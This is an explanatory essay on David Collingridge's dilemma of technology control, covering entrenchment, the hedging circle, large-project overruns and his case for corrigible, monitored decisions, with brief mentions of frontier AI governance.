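# The Collingridge dilemma: knowing a technology's effects and still being able to change it

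## What the Collingridge dilemma says

The Collingridge dilemma is the claim that people can change a technology cheaply while it is young, but cannot yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is expensive and takes years. David Collingridge made the claim in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), where he called it the "dilemma of control". His statement of it on page 19 ends with "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

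Collingridge worked in the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University in Birmingham and was active as a researcher from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. His field was science and technology studies, which examines how technical and social change affect each other. He drew his evidence largely from the technologies of his own day. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson mentions studies of nuclear power and of the major sources of air and water pollution, plus a longer history of the motor car.

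The dilemma is now much better known than the book. Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation (an approach to research policy that asks innovators to anticipate effects, reflect, include the public and respond) often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the reasoning behind it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), for example, says that the dilemma identifies a timing problem without explaining what produces it. That criticism is fair to the one-sentence version of the dilemma but hardly to the book, which has chapters on why technologies become hard to change, how generous forecasts help create the demand they predict, and how experts escape criticism.

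### Two problems, and the motor car

Collingridge began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's bad effects, which Croy (1996) sets out in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. People must know about the harm it does or is going to do, and they must still be able to alter it so as to prevent that harm. The dilemma is that these conditions tend not to hold at the same time. Early on, people can change the technology but don't yet know its harmful effects, which is the information problem. By the time they know, they have lost much of their power to change it, which is the power problem.

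Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the car. In 1908, changing how people built and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could have anticipated the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the drain on non-renewable resources or the changes in social life. Those effects are now well known, but the car and its use are very hard to change.

Officials looked at the car early. Britain's Royal Commission on Motor Cars reported in 1906, and according to a press summary from that year, *No Speed Limit for Motor Cars*, its most striking proposals were to abolish the twenty-mile-an-hour speed limit, raise taxes on cars, and spend the money on better English roads. Better roads also make a society more dependent on cars. The proposals suggest what a serious inquiry took the problem to be when a few rules might still have changed how the car developed, though they don't prove that no one had thought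 about exhaust fumes.

The length of this early period is less clear than the example suggests. American car registrations went from about 8,000 in 1900 to nearly half a million in 1910, so cars had already been spreading for some years by 1908. Liebert and Schmidt (2010) remark in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. Croy makes the same point with the electric car of 1990. It was a new product, but eighty years of experience with cars made its consequences far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car had been in 1908. "Early" therefore has to refer to how much people know about a technology's effects and how much already depends on it, because the date of invention is a poor guide to either.

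### The shape of the argument

Collingridge kept calling this a dilemma without ever writing it out as one. Croy did so for him, roughly like this:

1. Either a technology is at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or it is at a late stage, when change is expensive, difficult and slow.
2. If it is at the early stage, control is not possible.
3. If it is at the late stage, control is not feasible.
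4. So control is either not possible or not feasible.

Line 2 of the layout is stronger than Collingridge's own statement. He wrote that a technology *can* be controlled in its early stages, but that people don't yet know enough "to warrant controlling its development". A government in 1908 could have banned the petrol engine, but without a good reason to offer. Collingridge also called control "difficult, and not rarely impossible", so he did not rule out success.

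Control does not always fail. Parson points to four decades in which industrial democracies cut environmental burdens they already knew about and limited many of the risks from new technologies. Parson argues that this experience refutes only the most extreme form of the dilemma. The tension between knowledge and control is still widespread, and it helps explain why societies manage some risks so much better than others.

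Writing the argument out in steps also shows where it can be challenged. A critic can deny line 2 and hold that people can learn enough about a technology before it spreads. Another option is to deny line 3 and hold that late change is feasible, or that good decisions can keep it feasible. Croy prefers to deny line 1. He argues that most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that prediction improves by degrees.

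Liebert and Schmidt similarly divide the dilemma into three assumptions, about time, knowledge, and who has the power to act. They doubt that any of the three still holds well. They argue that much research now aims at a use from the outset, so people can debate its purposes before there is a product whose effects would need predicting.

An entry in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) describes the dilemma more loosely, as a constant trade-off between knowing a technology's impact and being able to influence it. A trade-off is milder than a dilemma because it may have a tolerable middle, when people know a fair amount and can still change a fair amount. The general argument cannot settle whether a given technology passes through such a moment, because that depends on facts about the technology.

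### Entrenchment, ignorance and corrigibility

*Entrenchment* is the process by which other technologies, firms, institutions and habits adjust to a technology, so that changing it means changing them too. Liebert and Schmidt compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. For the car, the track includes filling stations, repair shops, suburbs without a railway and the working lives of people in those suburbs. Parson adds that groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it, so changing it late involves a political fight as well as engineering work.

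*Ignorance* here is a technical term, which Roy and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Grappling with Ignorance*, distinguish from risk and uncertainty. Under risk, a decision maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as at a gambling table. Under uncertainty, the decision maker knows the outcomes but not the probabilities. Under ignorance, nobody can list even the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. The distinction between risk and uncertainty goes back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921, as Stirling (2010) recounts in *Keep it complex*. One of Stirling's examples of surprise is the halogenated hydrocarbons, chemicals that seemed inert and benign but turned out to interfere with the ozone layer. A careful estimate of the known dangers would not have helped much, because damage to the ozone layer was not among them.

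Stirling also notes that in cases like this one, dissenters warned early of effects that official assessments did not count as possible risks. A society can therefore be ignorant, for practical purposes, of something that a few of its members suspect.

According to Croy, Collingridge used the word in two senses. In the strict sense, nobody can list all the possible future states of the world. In the looser sense, nobody can predict a technology's consequences well enough to justify controlling it. The looser sense is enough to produce the information problem. For example, someone in 1908 might have guessed correctly that millions of cars would pollute the air of cities, but that guess would hardly have been enough to get a law passed.

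*Corrigibility*, as Collingridge used the word, is a property of decisions. A decision is highly corrigible when, if it proves mistaken, people can find that out quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does only small damage that they can put right quickly and at little expense. Being able to undo a decision is therefore only part of it. A permit that a ministry could withdraw tomorrow is not very corrigible if the harm takes thirty years to show. (AI alignment research uses "corrigibility" for something else, the readiness of an AI system to let people correct it or shut it down.)

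Genus and Stirling explain several related terms from the same book. The *control cost* of a decision is the cost of applying a remedy once the decision proves mistaken. *Flexibility* is how far a decision leaves other options open later; a system of many small production units is more flexible than one that relies on a few very large plants. A choice is *insensitive to error* when people find and fix its mistakes quickly, and when those mistakes add little to what the best option would have cost.

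### The pacing problem and the precautionary principle

Many writers equate the dilemma with the pacing problem, the idea that technology moves faster than law can follow. Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, credits the best account of the pacing problem to Larry Downes, who wrote in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Thierer calls the dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem" that puts more stress on social causes and implies a remedy, which is to control the technology while it is young. *The Moral Check* (2026) likewise presents regulators' lag behind AI companies as an instance of the dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats the pacing problem as a separate difficulty that makes the dilemma worse, and this seems right.

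A parliament that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the Collingridge dilemma. In 1908 it would not have known to write a rule about lead in petrol, and a century later it would still face the roads, firms and habits that had formed around the car. Parson observes that regulation also often lags where people understand the risk well: "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first", and clean them up afterwards. The two problems aggravate each other, since a technology that spreads fast leaves less time between the first clear signs of harm and entrenchment, and a slow legislature uses up part of that time.

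The precautionary principle is different again, because it is a rule about what to do. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement on environment and development, contains a weak form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective protection where serious or irreversible damage threatens. Thierer describes a strong form, under which governments should curtail or forbid an innovation until its developers prove that it will do no harm.

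The dilemma is a claim about timing and does not by itself justify early control. Someone can accept that a technology is easier to change early than late and still be unsure whether to act before knowing its effects. An early ban might prevent a great harm, but it might also prevent benefits that nobody could foresee, or restrict the wrong feature of the technology. To argue for early control, a person also has to judge how bad the unknown harms could be and what people would lose through the restriction.

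People do add such views, sometimes without saying so. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a proposal for measuring how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, concludes from the dilemma that the time to build governance infrastructure is now. The conclusion is reasonable if expertise and institutions are fairly cheap to build and useful however the evidence turns out. But it depends on that assumption, which would not hold for a ban, since a ban gives up a technology's benefits even if the feared harm never comes.

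### The possible answers

Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out against more pessimistic readings. His answer was to keep decisions correctable, so that people can still change course when they discover harmful effects. Others would try to learn more first, through technology assessment (the organised study of a technology's likely social effects) or other forecasting. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) offers early prediction of possible futures as one escape from the dilemma and agile, flexible regulation as another. A third approach is to treat the introduction of a technology as an experiment and learn through use, which TU Delft's *Managing Uncertainty and Ignorance* teaches alongside risk assessment and precaution. A fourth is to restrict a technology early, before anyone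 has established harm. These approaches can be combined, and an experiment with a technology, for instance, teaches little of practical use unless the people running it can still stop.

They disagree about how much anyone can foresee and how valuable it is to be able to reverse a decision. Reversibility costs money and sometimes reduces performance, and Croy objects that without some forecast of the likely mistakes, nobody can say how much reversibility to build in. They also disagree about how hard late change has proved in practice. Phase-outs, the deliberate ending of technologies already in wide use, provide evidence on this that Collingridge did not have in 1980. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems built on them, the dispute is over whether the early window, when people can still redirect a technology easily, remains open.

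## Why Collingridge thought prediction fails and late change is hard

Collingridge based his doubts about prediction on a theory of knowledge, and his belief that late change is hard mostly on studies of particular industries. He also thought the two problems make each other worse, because a forecast can help lead people to build a system that later proves hard to change.

### Popper, Lindblom and justificationism

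Collingridge took his theory of knowledge from Karl Popper, a philosopher of science who held that no amount of evidence proves a theory true. Scientists put forward conjectures and try to refute them, and a good theory is one that has survived so far. This is *fallibilism*, the view that any belief may turn out to be wrong, however well supported. Collingridge applied it to decisions and, on Croy's reading, concluded that no one can ever justify a decision.

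Collingridge argued against what he called *justificationism*, the view that a decision is rational only if the person making it can fully justify it. If admitting ignorance means admitting that a decision is irrational, officials and their advisers have a strong reason to keep quiet about what they don't know. Genus and Stirling describe strong pressure, under this model, to suppress uncertainty and replace it with probabilities. In Bayesian decision theory, for example, the decision maker gives each possible outcome a probability and a value, then chooses the option with the highest expected value. A planner in 1908 could have done this calculation correctly for the motor car and still left lead out of the list of outcomes. A Bayesian could sensibly add an entry for "something nobody has thought of", but that entry wouldn't tell the planner which part of the car to change.

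Collingridge took an account of how people manage without full justification from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. According to Genus and Stirling, Lindblom's 1959 article on "muddling through" contains two ideas. The first is that policy moves in small steps from where it is, though many small steps can add up to a large change. The second is that the people a decision affects keep pressing their own interests and adjusting to one another, which catches some of the worst mistakes a central planner would make.

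Collingridge tested this account on nuclear power in *Technology in the Policy Process* (1983). He rejected the ideal of an all-knowing planner because it requires information about future options that nobody can get. But Lindblom's method of "muddling through", making small changes and adjusting to the results, also worked badly for nuclear power, because a government can't build part of a reactor and adjust after seeing how people respond. Collingridge still kept Lindblom's method, and concluded that societies should avoid the technologies it can't handle.

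All this ran against the hope, common at the time, that experts could use technology assessment to study a technology's social effects in advance with something like the rigour that engineers brought to its design. Americans had begun to practise technology assessment in the 1960s, on subjects such as supersonic airliners and pollution, and in 1972 Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment to advise it. Collingridge thought that most efforts to escape the dilemma relied on this kind of prediction and were bound to fail. But he did think that people could learn something beforehand. Genus and Stirling point out that he wanted decision makers to learn from the record of similar past decisions, even when they knew little about the new technology itself.

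### The argument for the information problem

In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A government has good reason to restrict or redirect a young technology only if it can forecast the technology's harmful effects in some detail.
2. Those effects depend on how many people take the technology up, what they use it for, and what else grows up around it.
3. While the technology is young, nobody can foresee these things, and some of them have not occurred to anyone.
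4. So nobody can forecast the harmful effects in enough detail.
5. So a government has no good reason to restrict or redirect the technology while it is young.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3, because premise 2 is close to a truism and the rest follows if premise 1 holds. In support of premise 3, Collingridge wrote that a technology's future development "depends upon a whole bundle of unknown factors" (quoted in Liebert and Schmidt, *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*).

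The history of forecasting also offers some support. The economist John Kay gives the example of Stanley Jevons, who in 1865 published an exhaustive study of British coal, covering supply, demand, geology and technology. Jevons concluded that Britain would be unable to meet its future needs, and the chancellor, William Gladstone, devoted much of a Budget speech to the findings. Britain later turned to oil and gas while a great deal of its coal was still in the ground. Jevons had been careful, but his forecast depended on how other fuels would develop, and studying coal did not help much in predicting that.

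Collingridge needs a weak version of premise 3, in which people cannot forecast the particular harms of a new technology but do know some general things, such as that mistakes will come and that large plants are slow to alter. Croy points out that if people knew nothing at all about a young technology, they would have no reason to prefer one path of development over another and might as well pick at random. The weak version fits the petrol car of 1908 much better than the electric car of 1990.

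Collingridge's vagueness about "early" and "late" is also a problem for premise 3. If a technology counts as early whenever people can't yet foresee its effects, the premise is true by definition and no evidence could count against it. To test it, someone would have to define "early" by another measure, such as the number of users or the money spent, and then check how accurate forecasts from that period were.

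Premise 1 is an odd one for Collingridge to rely on, because requiring a government to have a well-supported forecast before it acts looks a lot like the justificationism he attacked. A fallibilist can act on a guess, so long as the decision is easy to reverse. The information problem is therefore worst for governments that insist on proof first, which helps to explain how Collingridge could treat the dilemma as serious and still think there was a way out of it.

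### What makes late change hard

The main source of the power problem is entrenchment, which Collingridge had already described in a 1979 article, "The entrenchment of technology". Refiners, for instance, could not simply leave the lead out of petrol, because carmakers had designed engines around it. Entrenchment can happen without anyone planning it, as each firm or household makes sensible adjustments to what is already there. These adjustments accumulate until a change would burden many people who never chose the technology.

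Economists later described a related process called *lock-in*. Pearson (2016) lists four advantages that, according to the economist Brian Arthur, help a leading technology stay ahead. Its unit costs fall as output grows, makers and users get better at it with practice, people adopt what they expect others to adopt, and some products become more useful as more people have them. Lock-in can outlast its causes, as Pearson illustrates with the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur's account differs slightly in emphasis from Collingridge's. The four advantages, known as increasing returns, explain why a rival struggles to catch up, while entrenchment explains why switching would be expensive for a society even if a good rival were ready.

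Institutions can also make a technology hard to change. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argued that industrial economies depend on fossil fuels through interlocking technical, institutional and social forces, which slow down climate policy. *Entrapment in large technology systems* (2000) describes a similar process at THORP, a British nuclear fuel reprocessing plant, where institutional commitments played a large part. *Momentum*, which presents the ideas of the historian Thomas Hughes, rejects the old belief that technology determines how societies develop, but accepts that strong forces, some from technology itself, influence what people build.

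Competition is a less obvious obstacle, since economists usually expect it to widen choice. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge argued that firms or countries can become so sure of the future that they compete only to get there first. Carmakers who compete over petrol engines produce better petrol engines, but they are poorly placed to ask whether the petrol engine was a good idea, because a firm that stops to look at alternatives may fall behind. The argument applies only where rivals expect the same future, since competition between rivals who disagree about it should produce more options.

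Collingridge also pointed to the *dogmatism* of experts, meaning the ways people with a stake in a technology avoid criticism of it. He thought experts tend to be too optimistic and too technical, and that they serve the large organisations that commission their work. Ordinary administrative practice is partly responsible, because some interests can pay for far more expertise than others and secrecy rules protect key facts from outside scrutiny. Sometimes one person dominates a field. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings were later used to set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Collingridge knew the subject well, having supervised a thesis on lead in petrol by McEvoy (1979).

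Collingridge expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong in a scientist arguing for a policy. The danger comes when only one side has experts or can see the evidence.

### Four signs of an inflexible technology

Some technologies are hard to change even before much depends on them. Collingridge named four signs of this: long lead time, large unit size, capital intensity and dependence on special infrastructure.

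With a long lead time, planners find out about a mistake years after making it, and by then they may have ordered several more plants of the same design. A large unit size means that they can't build a small one first and learn from it. Capital intensity means that most of the money is spent before the plant produces anything. Closing the plant won't recover that money, so the owner of a disappointing plant will often keep it running. Special infrastructure, such as the works that enrich uranium for reactors, has little other use, so closing the plant wastes that investment too.

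Large plants can still be a rational choice. Genus and Stirling stress that such technologies may bring real economies of scale once they are running, which lower the cost per unit. But if the decision to build one proves mistaken, the response is slow and the control cost (the cost of correcting the mistake) is high.

Some people may even want the features that make a technology inflexible. A state that wants central control of electricity has reason to prefer a few very large power stations, and nuclear engineers gain decades of demand for their skills. Telling them that nuclear power is inflexible might not change their minds. Collingridge's analysis is weaker here because he tends to assume that a sensible decision maker who noticed inflexibility would avoid it.

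Collingridge and Margetts studied the computerisation of Britain's social security system and argued that large government computing projects can show the same signs as physical infrastructure. Software is easy to edit in principle, but a benefits system that has to pay millions of people every week is harder to change.

### The hedging circle

The *hedging circle* is Collingridge's account of how a forecast can bring about the demand it predicts. His main example was energy planning, where it works like this:

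1. Planners forecast generous growth in demand, just in case. They think of error mainly as a failure to supply, since everyone notices a power cut and hardly anyone notices a surplus.
2. The available technology is of one kind, large central power stations, so planning for high demand means building more of them.
3. The new stations open, and consumers adjust to a plentiful supply by using more electricity.
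4. Demand rises, and the forecast appears to have been right.
5. Planners make the next forecast in the same way, with more confidence and from a higher starting point.

Inside the circle, building another large station looks cautious, while energy efficiency or small local plants look like a gamble. Genus and Stirling call this a fallacy. A Popperian would also object to step 4, because a good test is one the forecast could fail, and here the planners have helped produce the result they count in their favour.

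Long lead times make the problem worse. A planner whose power station takes ten years to build has to guess demand ten years ahead. Demand will nearly double in that time if it grows by 7% a year, but rise by only about 22% if growth slows to 2%. A small difference in the assumed rate therefore changes the number of power stations needed by several, and the planner has to order them before knowing which rate is right.

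Step 3 most needs evidence, and the evidence is patchy. According to *Infrastructure as complex adaptive system*, researchers understand relatively little about how a change in the supply of infrastructure alters demand for it, except in transport planning. The idea is plausible. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Envisioning surprises* describes supply and demand as evolving together, with charging points for electric cars as an example. But the circle alone doesn't show how much extra power stations raised demand in the post-war decades, compared with rising incomes or new appliances.

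A high forecast of demand doesn't reliably make itself true. According to InfrastructureNews, a New Zealand trade publication, demand for electricity in the American Pacific Northwest had grown by 7% a year for twenty years, and forecasters assumed that this would continue and predicted serious shortages by the 1980s. The Washington Public Power Supply System issued bonds to pay for five nuclear plants and began building them. The shortages did not occur when predicted, most of the plants never opened, and the bonds that failed lost nearly 90% of their value. Because most of the planned supply never came, this isn't a clean test of whether supply increases demand, but it does show that an inflexible technology can turn a wrong forecast into a very large loss.

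Energy planners still have some of the habits behind the circle. The Tyndall Centre's *Lessons from two decades of energy scenario development* (2026), a workshop review of British practice, includes among its themes a bias towards the status quo and the dominance of models built around supply.

### The cases in *The Management of Scale*

In *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge applied the four signs to large programmes, including system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle.

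Examples from housing, irrigation and spaceflight show why late change can be hard. In the 1960s, British councils quickly put up tower blocks made from factory-built concrete panels. In 1968 a gas explosion brought down one corner of Ronan Point, a London block that had opened only two months before. By then, many families were living in similar buildings. An irrigation scheme may need its dam and main canals before the first field gets any water. The space shuttle fleet had only a handful of orbiters, which needed their own launch facilities, and the loss of *Challenger* in 1986 grounded the whole fleet for more than two and a half years.

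In Texas McCombs' *Lessons Learned From the Space Shuttle*, the management professor Francisco Polidoro Jr. takes a more favourable view of the shuttle, presenting NASA's design work from 1969 to 1971 as a model for inventors. The shuttle's parts depended on one another so heavily that engineers could not test each feature alone, and going back on earlier choices helped them reach a workable design. This is compatible with Collingridge's view, because changing the design became much more expensive once NASA had moved from drawings to orbiters and launch pads.

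### A general law, or a fault of some large projects?

Collingridge's subtitle was *Big Organizations, Big Decisions, Big Mistakes*, but a set of well-known mistakes can't show how often large projects go wrong. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2016) measured this in *Big is Fragile* for 245 large dams built between 1934 and 2007 in 65 countries. Three in four went over budget, and eight in ten finished late. The average dam cost 96% more than its estimate, though the median overrun was only 27%, so a minority of very large overruns raised the average.

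Planners had typically expected a dam's benefits to exceed its costs by about 40%. A dam that cost at least 1.4 times its estimate had therefore lost its economic case before it opened. Ansar and colleagues worked out how many dams crossed that line and compared them with other kinds of project:

| Type of project | Number of projects | Share costing at least 1.4 times the estimate |
|---|---|---|
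| Large dams | 245 | 47% |
| Rail | 79 | just over 50% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 39 | 25% |
| Roads | 239 | 14% |

The gap between roads and dams fits Collingridge's account quite well. A road can open in sections, but a dam that is 90% complete is useless. Bridges and tunnels fit less well, because they too are useless until finished, yet they did much better than dams.

Dams in North America went over budget by 11% on average, and dams elsewhere by 104%, which suggests that size alone didn't cause the overruns. Ansar and colleagues suspect that part of the gap comes from bad forecasting, since North American firms advised on three-quarters of the dams and may have relied too heavily on their experience at home.

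Nuclear power supports the same conclusion. According to *Why British nuclear flopped*, each unit of electricity from Britain's newest plant will cost six times more than one from a modern South Korean plant or an early British reactor. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* argues that the United States pushed the technology too quickly, and that France showed the technology's flaws could be overcome. All these countries built reactors with Collingridge's four signs, so the signs can't by themselves explain why some did so much worse than others.

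On other points, the evidence from dams strongly supports Collingridge. Cost forecasts did not improve over seven decades. The World Bank's business cases for dams look like justificationism in practice, because they contained detailed calculations that benefits would exceed costs but usually little or no data on the alternatives. For the Guavio dam in Colombia, planners tested what would happen if costs rose by 15%. Costs rose to six times the estimate, and the utility that owned the dam went bankrupt.

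The sample contains no small dams, so this evidence can't show that a series of small ones would have done better. The dilemma is also about harmful effects that people discover late and struggle to put right, and a cost overrun is a different kind of problem.

The Kariba dam, between Zambia and Zimbabwe, is a more relevant example because it began as a success by the usual measures and is still extremely expensive to correct. Its builders finished the first phase in four years and within budget. Since then, water from the sluice gates has deepened the pool below the dam from 10 metres to more than 80, eroding the rock towards the foundations. Lenders have put up $295 million for repairs that should take at least ten years.

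I would not call Collingridge's finding a general law about large projects, since plenty finish near their estimates and the failure rate varies a lot by country and project type. The four signs are a better guide to how much a mistake will cost than to how likely one is.

They also help show when "late" begins. Dependence on the car built up over decades, and change did not become expensive in any single year. With a large dam or a reactor, most of the money is spent before it opens. Argentina and Paraguay, for example, began the Yacyretá dam in 1973 and fully completed it only in 2011. The World Bank's own auditors found that the Bank had several times had good grounds to stop the project before the main construction was too far along, but had not done so. Changing such a technology can become expensive before anyone has used it, and therefore before it has had most of the effects that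 people would need to observe.

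## Collingridge's answer: decisions that can be corrected

Collingridge advised people to respond to the dilemma by choosing technologies they can still change when a forecast fails, rather than by trying to forecast better. A government that took this advice in 1908 would have spent less time guessing what the car would do to cities by 1950 and more time asking how hard it would be to change cars, fuel and roads if the effects were bad.

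People still need knowledge to follow this advice, but they can get it. An engineer in 1908 could have said how long a factory took to build, how much money its owners would lose by closing it, and whether another product could do the same job.

Collingridge explained the idea in *Critical Decision Making* (1982), in a passage that Croy quotes. Someone is steering a system through surroundings they can't predict. They receive signals about how the system is behaving and can adjust it, though each adjustment takes time to work. If they have to choose between two systems, they can compare the systems themselves but not the pay-offs, which depend on the surroundings. Similarly, someone buying a boat for uncharted water can find out how quickly it turns, even though they don't know where the rocks are.

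Croy applied this to teaching software in 1996. Some programs of the time took over decisions from teachers, such as marking students' work, while others gave teachers information and left the decisions to them. Croy judged the second kind easier to correct, because a teacher can notice a problem and adapt at once. Making this comparison didn't require forecasting what either kind would do to schools.

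### Four properties of a correctable choice

Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, choosing systems that are easy to control, and keeping future options open. He considered these equivalent. He also recommended choices that are insensitive to error. The four properties are worth distinguishing because a technology can have one without the others.

| Property | The question people ask | What they measure |
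|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | If this decision is a mistake, can we find out and put it right? | Time and money needed to discover the mistake and remove it |
| Controllability | Can society change the direction of the whole technology? | How quickly, cheaply and fully a change of course takes effect |
| Flexibility | What else could we still do later? | Which alternatives remain usable, and the cost of switching to them |
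| Insensitivity to error | How much worse is a mistaken choice than the best one? | Extra cost of the mistake until someone fixes it |

The control cost and the response time are important measures throughout. The response time runs from the start of a problem until the remedy works, so it includes the time people need to notice it.

Genus and Stirling stress the difference between corrigibility and controllability. An industry can be good at correcting individual errors while the technology as a whole stays very hard to redirect. For example, a carmaker that has fitted faulty brakes can recall the cars within months, so the decision about brakes was fairly corrigible, but the recall does nothing to reduce a city's dependence on cars.

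When nobody can estimate the control cost in advance, Collingridge's rule was to prefer options with low fixed costs, which are the costs the owner has to pay however things turn out. The owner then has less to lose if the decision proves mistaken.

Collingridge admitted that keeping decisions correctable is usually expensive, but his wording is confusing. On page 33 of *The Social Control of Technology*, "control cost" means the cost of a remedy, so an easily corrected decision should have a low one. But on page 38 he writes that people usually pay for corrigibility with *high* control costs. This makes sense if he meant the cost of being ready to correct a mistake, such as the cost of monitoring and lost economies of scale. "Premium" is a clearer word for that, and it leaves "control cost" to mean the cost of a remedy.

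### An invented example: one large plant or ten small ones

The figures in this example are invented. A country expects demand for electricity to grow. It can build one large plant for 1,000, committing all the money at the start, or up to ten small plants at 115 each, adding them as demand grows. Ten small plants produce as much as the large one, so building small costs 15% more if the country needs all ten.

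| | Demand reaches half the forecast | Demand reaches the full forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One large plant | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Small plants, built as needed | 575 | 1,150 |

If a planner can give the shortfall a probability *p*, the choice is simple arithmetic. The small plants cost 575*p* + 1,150(1 − *p*) on average, or 1,150 − 575*p*. That is less than 1,000 when *p* is greater than 150/575, or about 26%. A planner who thinks a shortfall is more likely than that should build small.

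Collingridge would refuse to supply a value for *p*. The planner has no good grounds for choosing 20% over 40%, yet the two figures lead to opposite decisions. Whoever picks the number therefore effectively makes the decision, even though the calculation looks rigorous.

### Choosing without a probability

The planner can compare the possible mistakes instead. If the country builds the large plant and demand reaches only half the forecast, it spends 1,000 when 575 would have been enough. The mistake costs 425, or 74% of the 575 it needed to spend. If it builds small plants and demand arrives in full, it spends 1,150 when 1,000 would have been enough, so the mistake costs 150, or 15%. The small plants are much less sensitive to error, so on this comparison the planner should choose them.

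This rule, which decision theorists call *minimax regret*, selects the option whose worst mistake is smallest. A planner who was simply cautious, and wanted to keep the highest possible bill as low as possible, would instead choose the large plant, since 1,000 is less than 1,150.

A Bayesian can correctly object that comparing regrets implicitly assumes a probability here, because with only two options and two outcomes it always leads to the same choice as giving each outcome a 50% chance. The answer also depends on the premium. If each small plant cost more than about 133, the worst mistake would come from building small, and the rule would favour the large plant.

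Collingridge's better defence is that the table is incomplete, since it contains only the two outcomes someone thought of. Suppose the third small plant reveals an unforeseen design fault. The country has spent 345 and can change the design of the other seven. With the large plant, it would have spent 1,000 before learning anything. The same advantage holds if a cheaper technology appears or the law changes. The planner doesn't have to list these surprises, because the advantage comes from being able to stop after each 115 spent.

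Some of the example's assumptions favor small plants. One is that builders can finish them quickly enough to keep up with demand. Otherwise, the table should also include the cost of power cuts. Another is that faults appear early. If all ten plants release something that takes thirty years to make people ill, building them one at a time does not help.

The car raises a more awkward problem because it is already a small unit. A factory can build one quickly and buyers choose them one at a time, yet cars still became entrenched. Building in small units limits how much a builder has to commit, but a society can still come to depend on the product.

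That is presumably why Collingridge proposed further remedies. Genus and Stirling's list includes managing entrenchment, escaping the hedging circle, reducing the dogmatism of experts and avoiding the drawbacks of large scale. For lead in petrol, managing entrenchment could have meant insisting early on that carmakers also sell engines that ran on unleaded petrol. Genus and Stirling also conclude that governments should be wary of picking winners and of giving a favoured technology generous subsidies or tax breaks.

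### Monitoring

People can correct a decision only if they notice the mistake, so Collingridge wanted them to keep monitoring a decision after they had made it. He defined monitoring as "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error". Because the people doing it are trying to show that the decision was wrong, monitoring is closer to Popper's idea of a scientific test than to an ordinary evaluation, which checks whether a project has achieved its goals.

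An evaluation of teaching software, for example, might end after finding that test scores went up. Someone monitoring the same software would also look for damage to things that schools care about, which Croy says include privacy, cooperation and equal opportunity. People can use these values to decide what to check before they know the software's effects.

Croy also points out that in 1908 nobody had the foresight or the instruments to monitor air pollution from cars, so nobody could have said what monitoring it would cost. But not all monitoring has to target a suspected harm. Death registers and hospital records can reveal an unexpected rise in a disease before anyone knows the cause. They are slow and miss harms that don't affect health, but a society can keep them without having predicted any harm.

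Collingridge wanted monitoring to cover old technologies as well as new ones. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought scrutiny should continue as long as debate is possible, because any judgement that a technology is sound remains provisional. He imagined much of this scrutiny as public debate, and accepted that it might sometimes lead a society to reverse a deep commitment. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, drawn from case studies of past hazards, similarly recommends long-term monitoring and comparing a range of alternatives.

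De Jong (2025) warns in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* that, in practice, technological flexibility often ends up as periodic evaluation, which is generally not enough. Reviewing a reactor every five years, for example, does not make it easier to replace. The evidence also has to reach someone with the power to order a correction, and it has to do so while an alternative still exists. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) treats these two conditions as separate from having the technology or the knowledge.

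### Experts as open advocates

People who look for errors need experts. Collingridge did not expect experts to be neutral, so he wanted them to argue openly for a side and criticise one another.

Collingridge and Colin Reeve developed this view in *Science Speaks to Power* (1986). They argued against the belief that scientists can settle the facts and politicians can then base a policy on them. They thought this usually fails in one of two ways. In the *over-critical* case, rival groups have a lot at stake and attack each other's evidence so hard that more research produces more dispute. In the *under-critical* case, the powerful groups already agree on a policy, so evidence that suits them gets very little scrutiny. Kehoe's work on lead looks like an under-critical case.

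In *The Limits of Science for Policy*, Collingridge suggested that technical disputes may be no different from other political disputes. He compared an argument over farm subsidies with one over an industrial chemical, in which workers use scraps of evidence that the chemical is poisonous and managers deny it. Nobody expects a neutral scientist to settle the argument over subsidies. Interested groups argue and bargain until they arrive at a policy, which they may later change.

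Open disagreement could easily end in deadlock, and Collingridge's wish for several interest groups to share power, each with a veto, seems to make deadlock more likely. The groups can avoid it by choosing policies that don't require anyone to win the scientific argument. Two groups who disagree about future demand for electricity can still agree to build the first two small plants, because neither loses much if the other turns out to be right. With the large plant, they have to settle on one forecast before construction starts. Collingridge and Reeve therefore gave science a modest role in policy, which was mainly to stop governments from basing a policy on a single technical conjecture.

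Scientists who argue for a policy still have to follow the ordinary norms of science. Collingridge hoped that opposing experts could sometimes move closer to agreement by appealing to "background values" they share. Genus and Stirling reply that people often dispute those values too.

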